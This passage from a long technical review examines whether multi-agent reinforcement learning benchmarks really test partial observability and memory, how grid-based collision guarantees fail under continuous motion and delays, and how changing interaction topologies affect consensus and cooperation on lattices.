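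After the redesign, private information flow appeared in 9 of 11 scenarios instead of 1 of 5, which suggests that the change worked as intended. Memory still gave no significant advantage in any of them. This is possible because an agent may need information its partner has without needing to remember its own past. For example, if the partner's current position shows which ingredient to fetch, the agent can see what to do without remembering anything.

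The particle suite, MPE, was the only one in which every scenario met every criterion, but it contributed only three scenarios. Its largest memory gap was in a task where one agent sees the goal and can describe it to a moving partner only through a narrow message channel. The gap was smaller in a task where both agents can receive the goal information at every step through a wider channel. Tessera and colleagues used the same algorithm in both tasks, which suggests that the difference comes from what each task lets the agents know.

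### Agents that succeed without observing anything

In an earlier study, *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera and colleagues showed how agents can do without observation. In their game, four agents each choose an action and predict the others' simultaneous choices. Each agent sees only its two neighbours' previous actions, and the shared reward depends on the accuracy of the predictions. The game appears to require each agent to model the others.

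"Blind" agents, which received no observations, learned to do almost as well as those with normal observations. Agents that train together can settle on a fixed pattern of actions, which makes it easy for them to predict one another. To test these patterns, the researchers replaced two of the four agents with partners that followed fixed rules.

| Policy | Score with training partners | Score with two new partners |
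|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Reactive | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Recurrent, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Reactive, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 |

With new partners, the agents that could see did about as badly as the blind ones. Their observations contained useful information about these partners, but the agents had never needed to learn how to use it.

The researchers then trained new agents alongside two partners that repeated a cycle of actions, starting from a random point in each episode. No convention could reveal the starting point, so the agents had to infer it from what they saw. Recurrent agents learned to do this, reactive agents did worse and blind agents failed. The same kind of network learned to use its memory once the task required it, which is good evidence that the problem was the original game rather than the learning method.

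A convention can also make a policy look robust. In the 2026 audit, Tessera and colleagues added noise to the observations in two particle tasks, and performance fell more in the task where actions depended more on observations. A policy that makes little use of its observations will tolerate noise in them, but it may fail when its partner changes. An engineer who tested only for noise could therefore choose the policy that uses its observations least.

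### What the audit can and cannot establish

One objection is that the audit describes trained policies, not environments. Tessera and colleagues accept this and say a stronger or weaker algorithm could give different results for the same scenario. The clearest example is Hanabi, where players see everyone's cards except their own and have to learn about their own from hints, so memory ought to be useful. The memory gap was not significant, but Tessera and colleagues say their algorithms failed to make good use of recurrent networks there. How researchers set up the observations can also reduce the need for memory. In the earlier study, each Hanabi player could see the whole discard pile, which is a partial record of the game.

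How strong the objection is depends on how well the reactive policy plays, which the memory gap alone doesn't show. If the reactive policy reaches the best possible score, the scenario doesn't require memory, and no future algorithm can change that. If both policies play poorly, the lack of a gap may only mean that neither learned the task.

Training a recurrent network can also lower returns, which can hide the benefit of memory. In one fully observed Overcooked V1 kitchen, where memory was unnecessary, the recurrent policy's median return was 220 points below the reactive policy's. In the V2 version of that kitchen, it was 20 points below. Some of the improvement could come from memory becoming useful, but the two suites also used different training settings. Across the five kitchens they share, the recurrent policy's return improved relative to the reactive policy's in three and worsened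 in two. The finding of 0 of 11 therefore shows that these recurrent policies had no reliable advantage, but not that memory is useless in Overcooked V2.

To isolate how much memory helps when information is missing, researchers could measure the performance gap between agents with and without memory on the same task, under both full and partial observability, and subtract one gap from the other. *Recurrent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chemotherapy Control under Partial Observability* (2026) reports such a comparison for a single agent that chooses drug doses for simulated patients. Recurrent and memoryless methods differed little when they received the full state, but recurrent methods did much better when observations were incomplete and noisy. This pattern is better evidence that memory compensates for missing information than a gap under partial observability alone would be.

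The opposite error is also possible, because a significant memory gap does not necessarily mean that agents infer anything hidden. The largest gaps on the SMAX maps were in 2s3z and 3s5z, two scenarios where Ellis and colleagues' clock-only policies had matched normal ones on the original SMAC. A recurrent network can count steps, which a reactive policy without a clock cannot do, so memory may have helped agents replay a fixed sequence of moves. This is a conjecture, since SMAX is a reimplementation of SMAC and may behave differently, but researchers could test it by giving the reactive policy a clock.

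A gap does not show that an agent has learned what to remember, either. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (2026), agents solved the tested tasks even though the recurrent parts of their networks stayed frozen during training. The trainable layers learned to use whatever the frozen parts retained. The size of a gap may also depend on the reward. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) notes that earlier memory benchmarks kept the training signal fixed, so they did not measure how an exploration bonus affects the differences between networks.

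A more basic problem is that the information measures can show an influence of history where there is none. A reactive policy's action depends only on its current observation, so its true HAR is zero. Yet in one Overcooked V2 kitchen, the estimated share of remaining uncertainty explained by history was 0.26 for the reactive IPPO policy and 0.24 for the recurrent one. This is probably because successive observations resemble each other, so if the calculation doesn't fully account for the current observation, some of its influence appears to come from the past. Shuffling the actions does not correct this, because it also removes the influence of the current observation.

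A similar argument applies to private information flow (PIF). When agents act separately and randomize independently, agent j's action can depend only on what j has seen and done. If an analyst accounted for that full history, nothing agent i knows could improve the prediction of j's action, and PIF would be zero. Positive values must therefore come from an incomplete summary of j's history or from estimation error. They may still reflect something real about a task, as the change between the two versions of Overcooked suggests, but they are hard to interpret as amounts of information passing between agents.

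The rule for counting a property as present is also lenient. If there were no real dependence and the estimates were unbiased, an original value would exceed the average shuffled value about half the time, and the audit allows this to happen in any of up to four training configurations. Tessera and colleagues warn against treating the measures as strict pass-or-fail tests. The comparison of returns is the most reliable part of the audit because it doesn't depend on estimating mutual information.

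### Comparing agents that know more with agents that know less

The memory gap compares agents that receive the same observations but differ in whether they can remember. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) instead compares agents that receive different amounts of information about the state. It calls a task memory improvable if agents with more information do better, with other factors roughly equal. This comparison can show that hidden information matters even if no available algorithm has learned to remember it.

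A version of the game Battleship shows how to choose what information to give an agent when testing for partial observability. The agent fires at ships hidden on a grid, with one of three levels of information. At the lowest level, it learns only whether its last shot hit. At the middle level, it sees a board that records all its earlier hits and misses. At the highest, it also sees the ships. Memory could at best raise an agent from the lowest level to the middle one, because no record of past shots reveals the position of every ship. The middle level is therefore a fairer comparison for measuring how much memory could help. A large difference in performance between the lowest and highest levels might come mostly from information that the agent could never recover.

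Success with one-bit messages fell sharply when Hill and colleagues restricted the agents' view in their 6 by 6 grid. The hidden information therefore mattered to those agents, but the comparison does not measure how much of the loss they could recover with memory.

Tao and colleagues also show why "other factors" need attention. In several simulated-robot tasks, recurrent agents given only part of the state outperformed memoryless agents given all of it. Missing information cannot have caused that advantage, so the type of network must have affected learning in some other way. Results also changed with network width and the number of environment copies run in parallel. The suite, POBAX, therefore includes recommended settings for each task.

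POBAX includes several grid tasks in which memory is useful. One is 10 by 10 Battleship. In another, an agent tests rocks with an unreliable sensor and must remember which ones are worth collecting. There are also mazes in which the agent sees only a 3 by 2 area in front of it. In 30 runs per task, three algorithms with memory did better than an agent that used only its current observation, and worse than one with more information. We would expect this if the algorithms recover some, but not all, of what the observations leave out.

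These results show that a grid can test partial observability, but not that most grids do, because Tao and colleagues chose tasks that test it. They also left uncertainty about other agents' policies to existing multi-agent benchmarks, so POBAX does not fill the gap that Tessera and colleagues found.

### What follows for claims based on grids

Supporters of grid experiments can reasonably reply that the grid is not the cause of the problem. In MaBrax, where simulated robots move continuously, memory helped in only one of the five scenarios, and blind agents still earned substantial rewards in some of them. More realistic visuals don't guarantee that a benchmark tests memory either. *μVLA* (2026) compared robot controllers with and without memory on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and found no consistent difference. According to *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory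 Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents in three-dimensional, first-person tasks often rely on visual shortcuts instead of long-term memory. Such shortcuts are easier to find and remove in a small grid.

Sceptics had argued that a fully observed grid cannot show what happens when agents see less. They can read the same evidence differently, as a sign that some grids described as partially observable cannot show this either. High scores on such a grid would then not show that a method copes with hidden information.

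When a benchmark doesn't test partial observability, comparative claims are more vulnerable than existence claims. If agents deadlock on a grid where the hidden information is irrelevant, the claim that they can deadlock still holds. But if neither inference nor recall helps with a task, a method with memory will do no better than one without it, just as cart B's memory made no difference on the fully observed grid.

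Benchmarks for language-model agents need the same check, although the agents' memory is often stored outside the model. In *MASBench* (2026), agents gather resources with only a local view. Those with the memory module also have a stored map of what they have found, and the software adds relevant entries from it to each prompt. Testing the same model with and without these entries would show whether they affect its success. If they did not, a high score would be weak evidence that the agents can cope with a limited view.

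Tessera and colleagues measured reward, not accidents, so safety claims need further evidence. Two policies may earn similar rewards even if one causes rare collisions more often. A useful control for the carts is to run B with its sensor off, using the best fixed routine it can learn. If B still completes every run without a collision, its collision-free runs with the sensor on are no evidence that it can detect and avoid an unexpected cart.

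## What changes when movement and time are continuous

Even if carts A and B always know each other's exact position, they can collide if they move as physical vehicles do instead of jumping between cells once a second. The proof that they never collide assumed that B would stop as soon as it decided to wait, exactly one cell short of the crossing. A real cart keeps moving while it brakes, so B may not stop in time.

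### Four features that a grid removes

**Positions between cells.** On a grid of 2 m cells, A can leave the crossing in the same step that B enters it. Halfway through that step, A's centre is 1 m past the middle of the crossing and B's is 1 m short of it. If the carts are squares more than 1 m wide, their corners overlap at that moment, even if each cart fits inside a cell.

Two carts in the same place are in different states if one is parked and the other is travelling at 2 m/s, because inertia keeps the moving cart from stopping at once.

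Sensors, computers and brakes all take time to respond. A cart travelling at 2 m/s covers 0.5 m during a 0.25 s delay.

Agents in a Markov game, and in many lattice models of cooperation, act at the same moment, but real controllers run on separate clocks. If B checks the other lane once a second and a cart pulls into that lane just after a check, B can travel another 2 m before detecting the cart.

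These features need different remedies. Smaller grid cells describe positions more precisely but don't address slow braking. A faster computer shortens the delay, but the braking distance stays the same.

### The crossing with real brakes

Suppose both carts are 1 m squares travelling at 2 m/s, and B brakes at 1 m/s². A vehicle with speed v and braking rate d needs v²/(2d) to stop, which here is 4/2 = 2 m. Under the grid rule, B starts to wait when both carts are one cell, or 2 m, from the middle of the crossing, so it would stop in the middle, in A's path. With the 0.25 s delay, it would stop 0.5 m further on. The carts would touch after about half a second, before B had lost much speed.

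To stay clear of A, B has to stop with its centre at least 1 m from the middle of the crossing, which allows for half the length of B and half the width of A. The distance at which B must decide is the sum of several parts:

| Reason | Distance |
|---|---|
| Room for the two carts | 1.0 m |
| Braking from 2 m/s | 2.0 m |
| Delay of 0.25 s | 0.5 m |
| Up to 1 s until B's next look | 2.0 m |
| Total | 5.5 m |

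If B watches the lane continuously, the last part disappears and 3.5 m is enough. On a grid of 2 m cells, B would then have to decide two cells away instead of one.

The braking condition must also change. When B is 4 m from the middle of the crossing, a collision is possible if A is anywhere between 2 m and 6 m away, not just at 4 m. If each cart can run up to a quarter of a second early or late, the range widens to between 1 m and 7 m. The grid rule checks for only one position of A, which is enough only when both carts run exactly on time.

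The rule can also work at a lower speed. If B observes continuously and uses the wider condition for braking, it can decide one cell away and stop in time at any speed up to about 1.2 m/s. Giving way can therefore still work when movement and time are continuous, but the proof doesn't establish how early B has to give way or how fast it may go.

### When rounding to cells is harmless

Researchers often divide a continuous space into cells because many algorithms need a finite list of states. This is sound if nearby states have similar rewards and lead to similar futures, since a standard argument then shows that the error is bounded.

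Suppose a model keeps the real actions and time steps but rounds every new state to the centre of its cell. Let δ be the greatest distance between a state and the centre of its cell, and let L be the most that the optimal value can change per metre. One rounding then misstates the value by at most Lδ. The model rounds again at every step, but the discount factor γ reduces the weight of later errors, so the total is at most

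Lδ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = Lδ / (1 − γ)

Halving the cell width halves the bound. If the reward changes by at most M per metre, and one step multiplies the distance between two nearby states by at most K, with γK below 1, then L is at most M/(1 − γK).

For example, a cart on a straight lane might have M = 1 point per metre, K = 1 and γ = 0.9, which makes L at most 10 points per metre. In a 2 m cell, no point is more than 1 m from the centre, so the error is at most 10 × 1/0.1 = 100 points. With 20 cm cells, it is at most 10 points. The actual error may be much smaller than these limits, but it can be large on a coarse grid. If the time step is 0.2 s, a cart at 2 m/s moves 0.4 m per step. With 2 m cells, rounding returns the cart to the centre of its cell after every step, so it never moves in the model.

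Collisions violate the assumption behind the bound. Suppose a collision reduces the reward by 100 points. Two states can differ by a millimetre or less, with the carts touching in one and not in the other, so the reward can change by 100 points over an arbitrarily small distance, and no finite M is large enough. If one cell contains both states, any single reward for the cell is wrong by at least 50 points for one of them, however small the cell is. Smaller cells reduce the area affected, so the average error may shrink, but the worst error near contact remains at least 50 points.

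Contact also changes a cart's later motion. A cart that clips a rack may spin round, while one that misses it by a millimetre drives on. States that were almost identical are soon far apart, so K has no useful limit either. The bound therefore fails in the situations that claims about collisions cover.

A designer can protect an absence claim by treating a whole cell as dangerous if any point in it is. The model may then rule out some safe movements, but rounding won't make it allow a dangerous one. When other things move, this caution can rule out much of the grid. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) considers an obstacle that can move at most one cell per step. After three steps it could be in any of 25 cells, which is more than half of the 6 by 6 and 7 by 7 grids used in the experiments.

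### The cost of a finer grid

Dividing continuous positions and velocities into finer cells quickly produces more states than a computer can handle. A cart on a floor has two position coordinates and two velocity components. If each is divided into 20 bins, one cart has 20⁴ = 160,000 states, and two carts have 160,000², or 2.56 × 10¹⁰, joint states. Storing one four-byte number for each joint state would take about 102 gigabytes, and storing one for each action in each state would take more.

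Halving the width of every bin multiplies the number of states by 16 for one cart and by 256 for two. Making the error bound ten times smaller for two carts would require 100 million times as many states. Small grid worlds need fewer states partly because they leave out velocity. Two agents on a 5 by 5 grid have only 625 joint positions.

Jin and colleagues face the same problem with their shield, which replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. They tested it on grids adapted from the 2017 suite and proved that it never lets the agent break the safety rules, provided the designer supplies a safe fallback for every situation. They warn that fine discretisation can make such methods infeasible in continuous space. One alternative they mention is to refine the grid only where necessary. This would suit the crossing, because B needs precise information near the other lane and very little elsewhere.

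The fallback action is another obstacle. Jin and colleagues compared their method with a simpler shield that stops the agent at the last moment before a collision. This kept the agent safe because "stop" takes effect immediately on their grid. For a cart that needs 2.5 m to stop, the shield would have to brake earlier and treat states as unsafe once a collision has become unavoidable.

### From a grid plan to moving robots

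Researchers have studied the change from grids to continuous motion most thoroughly in multi-agent path finding (MAPF), the problem of moving many robots to their goals without collisions. A standard MAPF planner works on a grid with equal time steps. In each step, a robot moves to a neighbouring cell or waits, and two robots collide if they enter the same cell or swap cells. Researchers call this pebble motion because the robots have no speed, direction or momentum. Planners usually minimise the sum of costs, the total number of time steps all the robots take to reach their goals.

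Real robots can't safely follow the exact timing of a grid plan, because one late robot would endanger the others. *Persistent and Robust Execution of MAPF Schedules in Warehouses* (Hönig, Kiesel et al., 2019) presents a way to carry out grid plans even when robots slow down unexpectedly or their speed and acceleration limits are unknown. The method turns the plan into an action dependency graph, which keeps the order of events but discards their exact times.

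Suppose the plan sends A through the crossing in one step and B in the next. The graph has one node for each movement. Links between a single robot's movements keep them in order, and a link between the two robots' movements requires A to finish leaving the crossing before B starts to enter it. During execution, B's controller waits for a message that A has left. If A is ten seconds late, B waits ten seconds longer. Waiting for the message also prevents the corner collision between wide carts, since B no longer enters while A is leaving.

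This is probably the best example of a grid guarantee that still holds under continuous motion. It holds because the software enforces the order the guarantee depends on, instead of assuming that the robots will keep to it. The messages still have to be accurate, and every robot has to be able to stop before a cell it is not yet allowed to enter. At 2 m/s with 1 m/s² of braking, cart B would have to reserve its path more than one cell ahead.

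Keeping agents in a fixed order can make them wait unnecessarily. If agent A is due to cross first but breaks down before the crossing, agent B waits although the way is clear. Letting B go first would help, but changing the order carelessly can cause a deadlock. Suppose A has to pass through crossing X and then Y, while B passes through Y and then X. If B has priority at X and A has priority at Y, each waits for the other and neither can start. *Receding Horizon Re-ordering of Multi-Agent Execution Schedules* (2023) describes a graph with switchable links and an optimiser that repeatedly chooses a new order while preserving the guarantee against deadlock.

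### Grid planners under realistic motion

SMART is a testbed that runs grid plans in a physics simulation with thousands of robots. It converts each plan into an action dependency graph and then simulates acceleration, turning, communication delays and imperfect control. In *Analyzing Planner Design Trade-offs for MAPF under ADG-based Realistic Execution*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) used SMART to find out which features of a grid plan matter when robots carry it out.

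Their robots drive forwards and turn on the spot, on a floor divided into 1 m cells. They have a top speed of 0.5 m/s, accelerate at up to 0.4 m/s² and turn at up to 30° a second. Crossing a cell at full speed takes 2 s, and a quarter turn takes at least 3 s. In pebble motion, crossing a cell takes one step and turning takes no time, so a plan with many turns looks much faster on the grid than it is.

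The first experiment compared the sum of costs with the average time that robots took in the simulation. Plans with a lower sum of costs generally finished sooner, on all six maps and with every number of robots, but plans with the same sum of costs could take noticeably different times. A formula fitted to the sum of costs alone predicted the execution time with an average error of 17.8%, and one fitted to the number of turns alone had an error of 17.9%. Using both reduced the error to 7.0%, and adding further features of the dependency graph and the number of robots reduced it to 3.4%.

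In another experiment, Yan and colleagues varied which aspects of the robots' motion the planner modelled. Modelling turning cut execution time by 27–33% compared with assuming pebble motion, and adding speed and acceleration cut it by a further 17–20%. These gains were larger than those from a perfect grid plan. Planners that modelled turning but found only approximate solutions did better than one that found the optimal solution for pebble motion.

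Modelling turns made the planner more accurate, but it also reduced the largest number of robots the planner could handle within a minute by up to 40%. On the warehouse map, adding speed and acceleration gave little further benefit, perhaps because the robots' paths seldom crossed. Yan and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, leaving enough slack in the grid plan for each robot to be a fixed number of steps late. This made little difference with few robots and did harm with many, because every reserved step took up space that other robots needed.

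All these robots had the same speeds and turning rates. The ranking of the planners might change for robots that turn quickly, because turns would add little to their travel time.

### Robots that keep receiving new goals

In a working warehouse, robots receive new goals all day and the planner has to work while they move. Yan, Zhang and colleagues extended SMART to this case in *Lifelong Scalable Multi-Agent Realistic Testbed and A Comprehensive Study on Design Choices* (2026). Their testbed, LSMART, measures throughput, the rate at which robots reach goals. They ran ten 600-second simulations for each number of robots, with up to 2,000 robots on the largest map.

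The robots in LSMART travel at up to 2 m/s and accelerate or brake at 2 m/s², so they need 1 m, or one cell, to stop from full speed. A robot crosses a cell in 0.5 s at full speed, but takes about 1.4 s if it starts from rest and stops in the next cell. A plan with many short waits is therefore slower than you would expect from its number of steps.

The table compares expectations from grid models and earlier experiments with the results of the two studies.

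| Expectation | Result with realistic motion | Testbed |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter grid plans finish sooner | True as a strong trend, but not for every pair of plans | SMART |
| The best grid plan gives the best execution | False when a rival planner models turning | SMART |
| Letting robots share a goal helps when there are few possible goals | True, as in earlier grid experiments | LSMART |
| Frequent replanning over a short period works best | True with few robots, false with many | LSMART |
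| More frequent replanning keeps the robots better synchronised | Not reliably | LSMART |

The change in the fourth row comes from the larger number of robots, not from realistic motion, so a small test can mislead even when it models movement well. Varambally, Li and Koenig had already used robots with limits on speed and acceleration in 2022, when they tested 50 robots on a single map and favoured frequent replanning. LSMART confirmed their result with few robots, but with larger numbers, planning less often over a longer period gave higher throughput.

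That experiment also changed how far ahead the planners looked, because each looked ahead for exactly as long as the interval between plans. Yan and colleagues changed only the interval, using a different planner that always planned all the way to the goals, and found that more frequent replanning helped on two crowded maps. The advantage of less frequent planning with many robots may therefore have come from looking further ahead.

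More frequent replanning did not consistently help, because it can accumulate timing errors instead of correcting them. Before each new plan, the system estimates where every robot will be when the plan is ready, and the planner assumes that all the robots start from those places together. In practice, some are early and others late, so each new plan begins with a small timing error. This problem has no counterpart in pebble motion, because on a grid with synchronised steps the planner would know the starting positions exactly.

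LSMART also confirmed that modelling turns helps if the planner finishes in time. When no planner failed, the planners with the more accurate model always had higher throughput, while optimal and approximate planners had similar throughput. With more robots, the accurate and optimal planners failed more often and lost their advantage.

Both studies measured how efficiently robots worked, not how often they collided. The dependency graph is meant to prevent collisions whichever planner is used, so the results provide good evidence for comparative claims about speed but little evidence about the safety of a system without such a graph. Altmann and colleagues' robots, for example, planned separately and had no shared record of who should go first.

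### One task in three versions

SMART shows what happens when robots carry out a grid plan. A separate question is how different the plan would have been without a grid. *GRACE* (Zang, Mannucci and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator that can express the same task as a grid, a roadmap or a continuous space. A roadmap is a network of points joined by straight paths, on which robots can travel at any moment instead of in equal time steps.

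Zang and colleagues ran up to eight robots in a 5 m square, on four kinds of map. The continuous version included each robot's shape and its limits on speed and acceleration. In the other two versions, all robots were discs of the same size that could start and stop instantly. The grid cells were as wide as the discs, and extra rules against diagonal crossings and meeting at corners kept the discs apart during each move. The table gives averages as a percentage of the continuous result.

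| Version | Total path length | Time until the last robot finishes | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Roadmap | 108–118% | 52–61% | 0.16–1.6% |
| Grid | 123% | 61% | 2.4% |

The extra path length on the grid is about what geometry predicts. If a robot can move only north, south, east or west, its path through open space averages 4/π times the straight-line distance, or 127%, over all directions. Smaller cells don't shorten the path, because a staircase with many small steps is as long as one with a few large steps. The earlier error bound doesn't apply because it was derived for a model that keeps the real actions and rounds only the states. The roadmap does better because its paths can run in more directions, and adding more points brought the total down to 108%.

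Zang and colleagues warn against directly comparing the finishing times, which appear to favor the simpler versions. The time models differ, so a second on the grid is not equivalent to a second in the continuous version. On the grid, the robots appear to travel 23% further in 61% of the time, which would require roughly twice the average speed.

Zang and colleagues conclude that a roadmap was good enough for these tasks, which is reasonable for path length. However, the maps were static and fully known, and the simulator moved the robots along their planned paths without modelling the forces needed to follow them. The comparison therefore measures how much a grid distorts a plan. SMART is a better guide to how inertia and delay affect a plan.

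### A continuous guarantee carried out in steps

A continuous model doesn't remove the gap, because computers still act in steps. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that its agents never collide in continuous time, yet up to 2% of the agents broke the safety limits in simulation.

Their system has two layers. A learned policy gives each agent a nearby target every eight time steps, and a fixed controller corrects the agent's movement towards it at every step. For each of an agent's nearest neighbours, the controller enforces

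h = (r + m)² − D² ≤ 0

where D is the distance between the two, r is the safety radius and m is a margin for braking. The margin is a constant plus v²/(2d), where v is the speed at which they approach each other and d is how quickly they can brake. This is the stopping distance from the crossing example, now calculated continuously for every neighbour.

To enforce the limit, Guo and colleagues add a quantity μ, which is never negative, and define c = h + μ. As long as c is zero, h cannot be positive and the agent is safe. The controller removes the part of each proposed movement that would change c. If c has drifted away from zero, it also pushes it back, so that under the theorem's assumptions

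d/dt (½c²) = −λc²

for a positive constant λ. The right-hand side is never positive, so an agent that starts with c = 0 keeps it there. If every agent does this, no pair can collide.

The proof depends on the controller acting at every instant. In the simulation, the controller chose a movement and held it until the next step, while the distances changed. Cart B would have the same problem if it waited until the last possible point to brake. At 2 m/s, a controller that acts every 0.1 s could miss that point by up to 20 cm, and one that acts every 0.01 s could miss it by up to 2 cm. Guo and colleagues likewise report that their integration error shrinks as the time step gets shorter.

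Guo and colleagues name three causes of violations besides time steps. Each agent considers only its three nearest neighbours, and a new neighbour may already be too close when it becomes one of the three. An agent moving in a plane can satisfy at most two active limits exactly, so it may have to compromise when surrounded. Agents also estimate their neighbours' movements from imperfect observations. Guo and colleagues don't report how many violations each cause produced, so the whole 2% shouldn't be attributed to time steps.

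Across six simulated tasks, between 98.58% and 99.87% of agents stayed safe for a whole run, but a run lasted only 128 steps, or 256 for drones. In the task with the lowest rate, 1.42% of agents broke a limit. With three agents, that could mean a violation in as many as 4% of runs.

The learned layer also affected safety, although the guarantee does not depend on it. In a task where agents spread out to cover several goals, the fixed controller kept 97.60% of agents safe when they simply headed for their goals and 99.83% when they followed learned targets, probably because better coordination brought them close to their limits less often. A violation rate measured in light traffic may therefore underestimate the rate in heavy traffic, even with the same controller. Guo and colleagues found, however, that safety stayed close to 100% when they raised the number of agents from 3 to as many as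 21 on a map of the same size.

This method also has difficulty with contact. Guo and colleagues consider it less suitable for handling or carrying objects, where a robot has to touch things and can't just keep its distance.

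## What changes when the pattern of interaction is not fixed

Carts A and B are the only vehicles at their crossing, so each has one other cart to watch for. In a working warehouse, a third cart may turn into the lane, a fourth may drive out of radio range, and a new supplier's carts may arrive next month. Good sensors and brakes help with any single encounter, but the interaction topology (the graph of links between agents) determines which encounters happen.

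### What makes a link appear or disappear

In many grid games, each player deals with the same neighbours throughout. A designer can also change who interacts with whom on a schedule, for instance by shuffling partners after each round. An experimenter can copy either arrangement exactly, because it is set in advance and doesn't depend on what the agents do.

Other links change with movement. If carts can message only other carts within 10 m, two carts gain a link when they come within that range and lose it when they move out of it. The carts' policies therefore affect the graph. For example, a policy that sends many carts to one crossing also creates more links there.

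Agents can also create or cut links themselves by choosing or dropping partners, or by opening a channel that nobody planned. A test with fixed links can't show how the agents would have changed them.

### Reaching agreement through links that come and go

Suppose three agents hold the values 0, 0 and 12 and need to agree on one number. When the link between two agents is active, both replace their values with the average of the two. Only one link is active at a time, and the links alternate.

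| Step | Working link | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 1 | 2–3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 1–2 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 2–3 | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 1–2 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 2–3 | 3.75 | 4.13 | 4.13 |
| 6 | 1–2 | 3.94 | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The largest difference between any two agents is 3 after two steps, 0.75 after four and 0.19 after six. It shrinks to a quarter of its size every two steps, so the values approach (4, 4, 4). At every step, one agent has no link to the others, so someone who saw the graph at only one step would expect the three never to agree.

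If link 2–3 disappears permanently after step 1, the values stay at (3, 3, 6) from step 2 onwards. Agents 1 and 2 agree, but they cannot influence agent 3.

Jadbabaie, Lin and Morse (2003), in *Coordination of Groups of Mobile Autonomous Agents Using Nearest Neighbor Rules*, proved that agents that repeatedly average their headings with those of their neighbours converge to a common heading if they meet a condition called joint connectivity. The condition holds if time can be divided into consecutive windows, none longer than some fixed limit, so that the links that appear during each window together connect all the agents. The alternating schedule meets it with windows of two steps. The schedule that loses link 2–3 does not, because no later window contains a link to agent 3.

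Agents can reach agreement on both a fixed graph and a changing one, but on different values. If both links worked at every step, and each agent averaged its own value with those of all its neighbours, the three would approach 24/7, or about 3.43, instead of the 4 they approach when the links change. Agent 2 would have two neighbours and the others one each, so agent 2's starting value of 0 would have a weight of 3/7 and the other starting values 2/7 each. An experiment on the fixed graph would therefore correctly predict that the agents agree, but not the value they agree on.

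Joint connectivity must hold indefinitely, so no test run can confirm it. A designer can sometimes enforce it, for instance by making every cart exchange data with a charging station at least once an hour. Where links depend on movement, the agents' own choices may break it, since carts that head in different directions lose contact.

The agents can also agree on a wrong value. If agent 3 had a faulty sensor and kept reporting 12 without averaging, the alternating links would pull the other two towards 12.

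### Cooperation on a lattice

One grid result about cooperation has a long record, and researchers later checked it against how people behave. In a large population where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, defectors in a prisoner's dilemma always earn more than cooperators, so cooperation dies out if players copy those who are more successful. In *Evolutionary Games and Spatial Chaos*, Nowak and May (1992) asked what happens if players meet only their neighbours on a square lattice.

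The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes a model in which each player always cooperates or always defects, and has no memory. In each round, a player plays against its eight neighbours and itself, and adds up the scores. Two cooperators get 1 each, a defector who meets a cooperator gets b, and every other result is worth 0. Each player then copies the highest scorer among itself and its neighbours.

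When b = 1.9, a cooperator surrounded by cooperators scores 9. Along a straight border, each cooperator has three defecting neighbours and scores 6, while each defector has three cooperating neighbours and scores 3 × 1.9 = 5.7. The whole row of border defectors therefore turns into cooperators. A defector at the corner of a block of defectors, however, has five cooperating neighbours and scores 9.5, which is more than any cooperator can get, so defection spreads from there. These opposing effects let both strategies survive in constantly shifting patterns.

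Huberman and Glance objected in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993) that Nowak and May's players all update at the same instant, although few social systems have a clock that makes everyone act together. They repeated the simulation on a 99 by 99 lattice with one defector in the centre and cooperators everywhere else. Simultaneous updates reproduced Nowak and May's pattern, which still contained many cooperators after 217 generations. When players updated one at a time, everyone was defecting within about a hundred generations. This happened whenever the lattice started with at least one defector.

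The scores for b = 1.9 suggest why. When one defector on a straight border becomes a cooperator, the defectors beside it gain a fourth cooperating neighbour and score 7.6. They keep defecting because the best cooperator near them scores only 7. The new cooperator scores 4 and soon copies them. Cooperation therefore stops advancing along the border, while defection continues to spread at the corners.

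Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May replied in *Spatial games and the maintenance of cooperation* (1994). According to *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (2008), they argued that the benefit of spatial structure is general and robust across a variety of scenarios. Later work gives some support to both sides. *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) notes that one-at-a-time updating can raise or lower cooperation in Snowdrift games, in which cooperating is the better reply to a defector. It places Huberman and Glance's game in a region of payoffs made up mostly of Snowdrift games.

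Huberman and Glance's experiment refutes the claim that a lattice is enough by itself for cooperation, because the graph, the payoffs and the starting layout were the same in both simulations and only the timing changed. It doesn't show that lattices never help cooperation. They also found that cooperation increased when players acted on out-of-date scores, and that longer delays raised it further.

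### When people played on the lattice

Perc, Jordan and colleagues (2017) describe models in *Statistical physics of human cooperation* as a way to investigate what is theoretically possible, and experiments as a way to test what people actually do. On that view, Nowak and May had supported a claim about what is possible, and whether people on a lattice would cooperate more was still an open question.

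*Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) describes an experiment in which 625 people played a game on a 25 by 25 lattice, each with four neighbours. Others played the same game at the same time on a network in which some people had many more neighbours than others. Cooperation started at about 60% and fell to about 35% on both networks. *Gender Differences in Cooperation* reports what appears to be the same experiment, with 1,229 students from 42 high schools in Aragón, Spain, which would put 604 on the second network.

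If people cooperate equally on two fixed networks, both networks could still be promoting cooperation. To rule this out, researchers need to compare fixed networks with a setting in which people keep changing neighbours. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) analysed such a comparison with 400 players in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*. Fifteen groups played on a fixed lattice, and ten played with neighbours that changed after each interaction. The paper concluded that the way people updated their choices did not promote cooperation in either setting. *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* compared five fixed networks in 24-person games and found no significant effect of topology.

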